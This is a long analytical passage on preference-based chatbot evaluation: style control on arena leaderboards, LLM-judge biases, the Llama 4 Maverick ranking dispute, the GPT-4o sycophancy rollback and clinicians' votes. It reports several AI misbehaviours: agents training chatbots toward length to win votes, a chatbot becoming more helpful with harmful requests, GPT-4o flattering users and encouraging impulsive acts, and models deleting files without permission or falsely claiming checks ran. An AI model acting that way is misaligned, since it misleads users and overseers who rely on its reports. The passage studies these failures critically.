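Here $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of models $i$ and $j$, $z_{ij}$ is how far model $i$'s answer exceeds model $j$'s on the feature, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If $\gamma$ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

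LMSYS first measures the difference in length between two answers as $(L_i-L_j)/(L_i+L_j)$, where $L$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes.

A computer estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together. Because every model has its own strength, $\gamma$ depends mostly on whether a model does better than usual against the same rival when its answer is longer than usual.

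Suppose that model A beats model B in 55% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.20. A's answers always have 600 tokens and B's have 300, so the relative difference is 0.33. If the standard deviation is 0.30, then $z$ is 1.11. LMSYS estimated a $\gamma$ of 0.267 when it controlled only for length, so length accounts for $0.267 \times 1.11 = 0.30$ of the log-odds. That leaves

$$\beta_A-\beta_B = 0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10$$

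A led B by 35 Elo points before the adjustment and now trails by about 17. The adjusted ratings predict that B would win about 52% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length, although no voter saw such a pair.

Similar reversals happened on the real leaderboard. When LMSYS controlled for length, lists, headers and bold text, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which means an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

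In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers, in which case adjusting for tone would also remove some of the effect of quality.

### 137,000 French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied many more features on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.) They had 137,293 votes with a clear winner, all from conversations in French, and 116 models with at least 100 comparisons each. They measured only the text on screen when the user voted, which excludes later text from the 11% of conversations that continued after the vote.

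They estimated 13 features together: five kinds of formatting, length, and seven measures of language, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. These are the changes in the odds of winning for each additional standard deviation of a feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
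| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | — | — | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | — | — | +16.8% |

A 19% increase in odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 54%. Most of the formatting estimates shrink as Zilinskas and colleagues add features, because long answers tend to have more of every feature. If bold text and lists always appeared in the same proportion, $\gamma_1 z + \gamma_2 z$ would equal $(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)z$, and only the sum of the two coefficients could be estimated from the votes. The proportion varies in real answers, but not enough to keep the estimate for lists significant in the last column.

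The associations with bold text and vocabulary variety hold up better than the rest. Zilinskas and colleagues measure vocabulary variety by averaging the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. This measure is almost unrelated to length, but it may partly reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms also make vocabulary more varied.

The 16.8% figure may be less reliable than it looks, though. The same model includes a second measure of variety, the share of different words in the whole answer, whose association with winning is −26.3%. When two measures of nearly the same thing get large coefficients with opposite signs, each may be partly offsetting the other. The second measure also falls automatically as an answer gets longer, so its coefficient probably reflects some of length's association with winning. Refitting the model without the second measure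 would test both possibilities.

Length mattered most among shorter answers, where one more standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning a vote, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This suggests that users mainly wanted complete answers rather than simply liking long ones.

Knowing an answer's style doesn't help much in predicting individual votes. The statistical model that included formatting predicted the winner correctly 63.5% of the time, and adding length and language raised this to only 64.2%. But a small advantage over thousands of votes can move a chatbot far up a leaderboard where scores are close. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on its own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

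### Do the adjusted rankings measure capability better?

GPT-5.3 in first place may look more plausible than GPT-5.3 in 47th, but that impression depends on what people already believe about the models. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. These are the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw votes | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
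|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

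Controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks. These aren't seven independent results, because the benchmarks share many of the same models, and each difference is small enough to be chance. There is therefore no evidence that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability, and there is a slight hint that it moves the ranking further away.

The comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved a long way on the live leaderboard, because they aren't among the 38 models matched with the Epoch index. Most of the benchmarks in the index test difficult science, mathematics and coding, whereas much of what people ask a public chatbot is easier. An adjusted ranking could therefore be a better guide to which model answers everyday questions correctly, even if it agrees no better with FrontierMath.

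### Two sets of votes from RSI Arena

If coefficients of this kind measured a fixed taste for style, they should be similar wherever people vote. RSI Arena is a small test of that. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chatbot, and visitors voted on the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further, and visitors voted again in a second arena. Huang and colleagues define the features as LMSYS did, so their coefficients are roughly comparable with Arena's from 2024. (Those from Compar:IA aren't, because Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute differences instead of relative ones.) The 95% intervals are in brackets:

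| Feature | First arena | Second arena | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

The estimates for the two new arenas come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. The differences between their coefficients for length and bold text each have a p-value of about 0.09, although they look large. The clearest difference from Arena is the coefficient for lists, which was much higher in both new arenas. This is a good reason not to borrow coefficients from another site, since they depend on the models, the voters and the questions.

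Style control can also hide a clear preference. In the second arena, the best of the ten chatbots, trained by GPT-6 Astra, was about level with NVIDIA's own version of the model after style control, with 1,061 points to 1,054. Without style control, NVIDIA's version led by 1,134 to 1,041. In a late round of 65 direct comparisons, NVIDIA's version won 39 and the Astra-trained chatbot won 18. The unadjusted figures are a better guide to which chatbot users prefer.

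In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. At least one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its chatbot to write more. Human developers have the same incentive to please voters, as the 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed.

Writing more isn't always a trick, however. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first arena, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. In the second, its median rose to 508 tokens, and its deficit to NVIDIA's version had shrunk from 207 points to 35, even after style control. If the control worked perfectly, length alone couldn't have caused that gain. Either the longer answers were more useful, or a single coefficient doesn't fully capture how much people dislike very short answers.

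### Bias or quality

The main objection to style control is that it may remove real differences in quality from the scores. If someone asks for a week of dinners in a table, providing the table is instruction fidelity, even though software counts it as formatting. A clear layout can also make an answer better when nobody asked for it. If stronger models write clearer and more complete answers, controlling for layout and length understates how much better they are.

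Votes alone can't show how often this happens. Suppose that voters care only about how complete an answer is, and that the difference in completeness between two answers is $c = kL + e$, where $L$ is the difference in length and $e$ is everything else. If completeness has a weight of $w$, the log-odds are

$$(\beta_i-\beta_j) + wc = (\beta_i-\beta_j) + wkL + we$$

A style-control model would give a length coefficient of roughly $wk$, even though these voters don't care about length. Voters who ignored completeness and liked long answers could produce the same coefficient. Adjusting for length would correct a bias in the second group's votes but discard information about quality from the first group's.

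Some patterns in the French votes support the quality explanation. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when users asked for code, but 6.1% lower odds when they asked for a piece of writing. The association between bold text and winning disappeared for translations, where bold text has little purpose. Voters seem to like formatting more when it suits the task. But Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, a method they haven't validated, and about a third of requests fitted no category.

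Other evidence suggests that presentation can mislead people about substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an accidental experiment on Compar:IA. When a model had already answered a question, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, but a fault made stored ones appear almost at once, in a median of 0.3 seconds. For the same question, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points.

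Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial and incorrect when it appeared at once. This is strong evidence of a halo effect, and style control can't correct for it because the length and formatting are identical. The reasons voters give for their choices therefore aren't reliable evidence of what influenced them.

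An arena could test formatting in the same way. Both LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues call for randomised experiments. The site would randomly show a finished answer with or without its bold text and headers, keeping the words the same. Any difference in win rate would then come from the formatting.

That would establish the cause, but not whether the effect is a bias, since people may prefer the formatted version because it's easier to use. The experiment therefore also needs to measure something like how quickly and accurately readers can find a fact in the answer. Formatting that wins votes is part of quality if it helps readers use the answer, and a bias if it only makes them think the answer is more accurate.

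Length is harder to test because lengthening an answer also changes its content. Researchers could instead add either useful information or filler of the same length. Any gain in votes from the filler would measure how much voters like length, and any further gain from the useful information would measure how much they value the added content. When a request specifies a format, raters could mark whether each answer complied, and the arena could leave the requested features out of its style adjustment.

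### SOS-Bench and the judges of 2024

LLM judges may weigh style differently from people. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM judges' preferences match more concrete measures of alignment. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took the judges' preferences from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4.

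In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2025, Feuer and colleagues wrote that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with the concrete measures, a stronger claim than some of their own figures support. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so there could be no true correlation or a strong one.

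The results from training are more convincing. Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that had already learned from example answers. They compared each with a copy that had also trained on preferences. All scores are percentages:

| Starting data | Judge's preference | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
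| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Preference scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. Knowledge scores fell each time, and instruction following never changed by more than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. A developer who reported only the judge's score would have greatly exaggerated the progress. The Magpie model's safety score did improve by 5 points, so the preference score had some relation to substance.

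Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to compare answers on five qualities as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The style figure is weaker evidence than it seems because each judge gave both the style and the overall verdicts, and those style verdicts may have mostly reflected the judge's overall impression. The correlation is also between whole models' scores, where averaging removes most of the disagreement about single answers.

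Altering the answers was a better test. Feuer and colleagues rewrote the best model's answers in several ways, with these effects on its score:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Voters penalized sarcasm much more than an error, which is alarming. The comparison isn't quite even, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error was in one place. Still, a sarcastic answer can be correct, and a single wrong fact can make any answer useless.

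### Judges in 2026

The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones behave differently in some respects. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same bias tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Beyond chance, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of the newer judges, compared with 21 and 37 for the two older ones.

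GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges marked them down, sometimes so much that they rejected the better answer once it had been padded. This is only partly a mistake, since padding makes an answer less clear. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the new judges as much as the old ones. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not be the only cause.

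Two other tests had different results on length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias towards longer answers in 21 judges, though it used one set of questions and warns against generalising. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges clearly preferred expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was neutral. A correction for length that suits one judge could therefore make another worse.

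Telling an AI judge to prioritise accuracy may not change its verdicts much. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions from Arena-Hard v2.0, whose official setup now includes style control. Instructions that prioritised accuracy moved the total score by only half a point out of 100. They changed the result on 26.9% of questions, but rerunning the original instructions changed 21.2%. The judge may not have followed the new instructions, or it may already have been prioritising accuracy, which would be natural for coding and mathematics questions.

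Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with human labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* casts doubt on this defence with its finding that judges blind to the quality being assessed still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

None of these studies repeats SOS-Bench's comparison with newer judges. RSI Arena comes closest. In its first arena, two benchmarks scored by LLM judges, WildBench and Arena-Hard, had rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with people's votes, compared with 0.10 for a mathematics competition. So LLM judges still seem to agree with voters more than tests with fixed answers do. Between the two arenas, the chatbots' gains in votes were not clearly related to their gains on 12 capability benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19), though ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The chatbot trained by MiniMax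 M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters after style control. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a chatbot gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

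## Two 2025 releases judged by users' approval

The RSI Arena chatbots were an experiment, but companies also rely on people's approval when they release products, and in April 2025 this went wrong twice. Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with an arena rating that belonged to a different version. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

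### Llama 4 Maverick in 2nd and 32nd place

Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025 for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta promised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena) for an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta failed to point out that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

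The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives these ranks:

| Version | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Released, on 12 April | 32nd |

On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results so that people could judge for themselves. It wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder found that the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

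Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality people saw elsewhere on services that were still setting the model up, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Faulty set-ups may well explain some of the early complaints, but the arena had still ranked a customised model.

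The score of 1417 measured how much voters liked the experimental version's answers. Meta used it to support a claim about value for money, but paired it with a different model's price. Even with the experimental version's own price per token, the comparison would have been incomplete, because longer answers use more tokens and so cost more.

Ranking the released version before the launch would have exposed the mismatch, but it wouldn't have shown whether the tuning had improved anything besides appeal. Testing that would require giving both versions the same questions with known answers and the same instructions that a program can check. The released version did reasonably well on capability tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release, although The Decoder reports a score of only 28.1% on a test of understanding very long stories, compared with 90.6%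 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without comparable results for the experimental version, its higher rank could reflect better answers as well as a more pleasing style.

Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting probably explain a small part of the gap. Tone may explain some of the rest. The experimental version dropped when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as style. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but after controlling for model strength and style, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero, so emoji didn't win votes on average, though they may have helped Maverick.

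### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta may also have benefited from testing many versions and publishing only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the arena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the arena.

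Choosing the highest of several ratings favours luck. Suppose that $N$ versions are equally strong, with true rating $R$, and that each measured rating has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best measured rating will on average be

$$R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions and about 2.0 for 27. With 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, $\sigma$ is about 11 Elo points, so the luckiest of 27 identical models would appear about 22 points too strong.

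Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap less likely to be due to chance alone.

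The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary of a simulation, but at about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. LMArena points out that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. The formula above gives about 14 points if each of 50 identical models has 3,000 votes, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck.

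But new votes don't remove real differences between versions. LMArena argues that any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means "more popular". Suppose that versions vary equally and independently in appeal and fidelity, and that voters give these weights of 0.7 and 0.3. When a developer picks the most popular version, about 84% of the lasting gain in its rating will come from appeal ($0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$) and the rest from fidelity.

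Nobody outside Meta knows how the 27 versions scored, so it's impossible to calculate how much selection contributed to the model's second place. LMArena called the model customised, so deliberate tuning clearly played some part.

Singh and colleagues also tested what developers could gain from the arena's data. They trained the same base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the arena. These are its results on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

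| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They interpret this as overfitting, meaning improvement on one test that doesn't carry over to others. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about human votes. The interpretation is also doubtful because practice on real requests could teach a model to do what people ask without teaching it more facts, and MMLU would miss that gain in fidelity. A test of checkable instructions would have been more informative.

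The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena says its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer do so. Private testing was common, since LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

### Arena's rules since then

Arena has fixed the most obvious problem in the Maverick case. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a rating at launch for a model available early on Arena to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The 30 April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can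 affect a model's tone) for public models. The current version no longer mentions this option.

Arena has only partly addressed selection. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised to label models "provisional" if their developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes arrived. Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This label covers every model tested anonymously before release, a broader group than promised, but the policy requires only "enough" new votes instead of 2,000.

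Those votes would remove the bias if the old ones were discarded, but would only reduce it if they were kept. For example, if 1,000 early votes overstate a model's strength by 22 points and 2,000 new votes are unbiased, using all 3,000 leaves an error of about 7 points. Arena has done something similar to discarding early votes at least once, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards to votes from 1 July 2026 onwards.

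Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Private tests give developers useful early feedback, but Arena also sells evaluations to them, so it has a financial reason to keep them happy.

More promisingly, Arena now measures some things without asking people which answer they prefer. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens while they carry out tasks, such as how often users have to correct them. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It covers failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never happened. A user might well approve of an answer that falsely reports a successful check, so such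 failures could easily go undetected in votes.

These measures need validating too. Until 30 September 2026, Agent Arena's "Steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that followed the request the first time earned no credit. Arena then changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, which makes it a better measure of instruction fidelity.

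### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

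OpenAI explained in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In a longer account from 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

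The longer account describes what OpenAI knew before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None |

The experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery itself. When their impressions conflicted with the good figures, OpenAI went with the figures. Its safety tests didn't catch the flattery because they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide.

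The user trial measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI took the results as evidence that the update was better for users, which is a broader claim than that users approved of it. The update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback it had trained the model to win. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between such similar measures is closer to reliability than to validity.

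### How far the thumbs ratings were to blame

OpenAI's explanation is that the new signal weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.9 points higher. If thumbs ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, training favours flattery when

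$$0.9w > 0.6(1-w)$$

or when $w$ is above 0.4. Two changes that each raised the share from 0.30 to 0.37 would be harmless separately, but together they would raise it to 0.44 and tip the balance.

This fits OpenAI's report that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. Some of the approval in the trial may also have been deserved, since better memory and fresher data can make answers more useful. Thumbs ratings also contain information about quality because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

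A tester could measure sycophancy directly, without relying on users' ratings. For example, they could give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask how likely it is to succeed. If the model is consistently more optimistic when the plan is presented as the user's, the difference measures flattery. OpenAI could have run such a test on the old and new versions before the release.

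Better tests of instruction fidelity might not have helped. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it wrote. The answer did what the user asked, and a user who really had an eating disorder might have given it a thumbs-up, but it was dangerous. Only a separate safety judgment would have marked it as a failure.

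### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch based on experts' impressions alone if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test updates early, to announce even small changes along with their known limitations, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

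The commitment to block launches is the most important of these because it keeps a high approval score from offsetting a failure on another quality. It is also the hardest to verify in 2026. Anyone can read Arena's current policy, but outsiders rarely learn when a company decides not to release an update.

*Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a public leaderboard, checks released models for 37 behaviours, including whether they avoid sycophancy and accept corrections gracefully. Such tests can identify a flattering model soon after its release, but by then people are already using it.

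## Clinicians' preferences compared with their safety ratings

Ordinary users who approve of bad medical advice may not know that it's bad. Clinicians are more likely to notice, so their votes should track safety better. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested this with data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare answers to medical questions without knowing which models wrote them. The study covers 26,804 comparisons of 13 language models by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

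The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. A score of +2 means a strong answer, and −2 means a dangerous or seriously misleading one. A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 or lower as a failure.

### Two judgements of the same answers

This design is stronger than most comparisons between preference and another quality because the same raters make both judgements about the same answers to the same cases, as in the study that rated images on seven scales. If a clinician votes for answer A but scores it −1 for harmlessness and answer B +1, a different prompt or a stricter rater can't explain the conflict. Unless one of the scores was a mistake, the clinician chose A for some reason other than harmlessness.

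A halo effect could make clinicians' votes and safety ratings agree too closely, so conflicts between them are more informative than agreement.

Elhassan and colleagues measure conflict in two ways. Let $s_w$ be the score a clinician gave the chosen answer on some quality, and $s_l$ the score for the rejected one. The safety contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which $s_w < s_l$, meaning the clinician chose the answer they had rated worse. The safety non-informativeness rate also counts ties, so it is the share of pairs in which $s_w \le s_l$.

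They calculated both for 5,168 comparisons, about 19% of the total. The last two columns follow from the published rates:

| Quality | Chosen answer worse | Chosen answer no better | Equal scores | Chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

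In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these qualities.

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the second column in concluding that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but most of that column consists of ties. If both answers score +2 for harmlessness, no vote could favour the safer one, and the clinician may sensibly choose the clearer one. A five-point scale also hides small differences in safety. Separating ties between two safe answers from ties between two dangerous ones would help.

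When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated as less harmful 93% of the time ($54.0/58.0$). When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the answer they had rated as more accurate 97% of the time. Both figures would be about 50% if votes were unrelated to safety. A clinician's vote therefore seems to be a good guide to which of two answers that clinician considers safer, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use.

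A halo effect probably inflates the 93%. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, a paper from the same laboratory, report how much higher MOOVE's clinicians scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, and the same gap for an LLM judge:

| Quality | Clinicians | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and completeness | +1.05 | +0.32 |
| Clarity | +0.87 | +0.22 |
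| Agreement with guidelines | +0.84 | +0.28 |
| Harmlessness | +0.76 | +0.03 |
| Fairness | +0.48 | +0.03 |

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the judge is bad at detecting differences in safety and fairness. They may be right, but a gap of nearly half a point in fairness is surprisingly large for answers to medical questions, which suggests that some clinicians rated the answer they preferred higher on every criterion. Having one group of clinicians vote and another rate harmlessness would show how much of the agreement between votes and ratings remains without this effect.

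### What predicts a clinician's vote

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the same 5,168 votes from three groups of features. They measured how well each group did with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that a statistical model using the features gives to the votes clinicians actually cast, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the same probability for a model that ignores the features. Perfect prediction gives 1 and useless features give 0. Unlike an ordinary R², it isn't a share of variance.

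If the null model gives each answer a 50% chance, $0.5^{\,1-R^2}$ is the average probability that the fitted model gives to the clinician's actual choice (a geometric average). This makes the results easier to interpret:

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Share of the three groups' total | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 48.3% | 73% |
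| Refusing, or escalating the case | 0.0002 | under 0.1% | 50% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | — | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call the third group "surface" features and say that these outweigh safety. But the difference is small, and the shares are misleading because the groups overlap. Their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, above the 0.731 that all the features achieve together. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could belong to either group.

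A halo effect could explain this overlap, but so could complete answers really being safer, and the votes aren't enough to tell which is right.

Cautious behaviour hardly predicted the votes, partly because it was rare. Elhassan and colleagues found that models refused to answer in only about 1.5% of cases, whether short or long. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because if about 3% of pairs contained one refusal and refusals always lost, the pseudo-R² would be about 0.03, far above the observed 0.0002. Clinicians therefore don't seem to have consistently voted against refusals, which is mildly reassuring for developers who worry that voters will always prefer a reckless answer to a cautious one.

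### Is completeness a surface feature?

The label "surface" fits length but not completeness. An answer that recommends a drug without mentioning that it is dangerous in pregnancy is both less complete and less safe. The rating scale reflects this, since leaving out key constraints is one reason for a score of −1.

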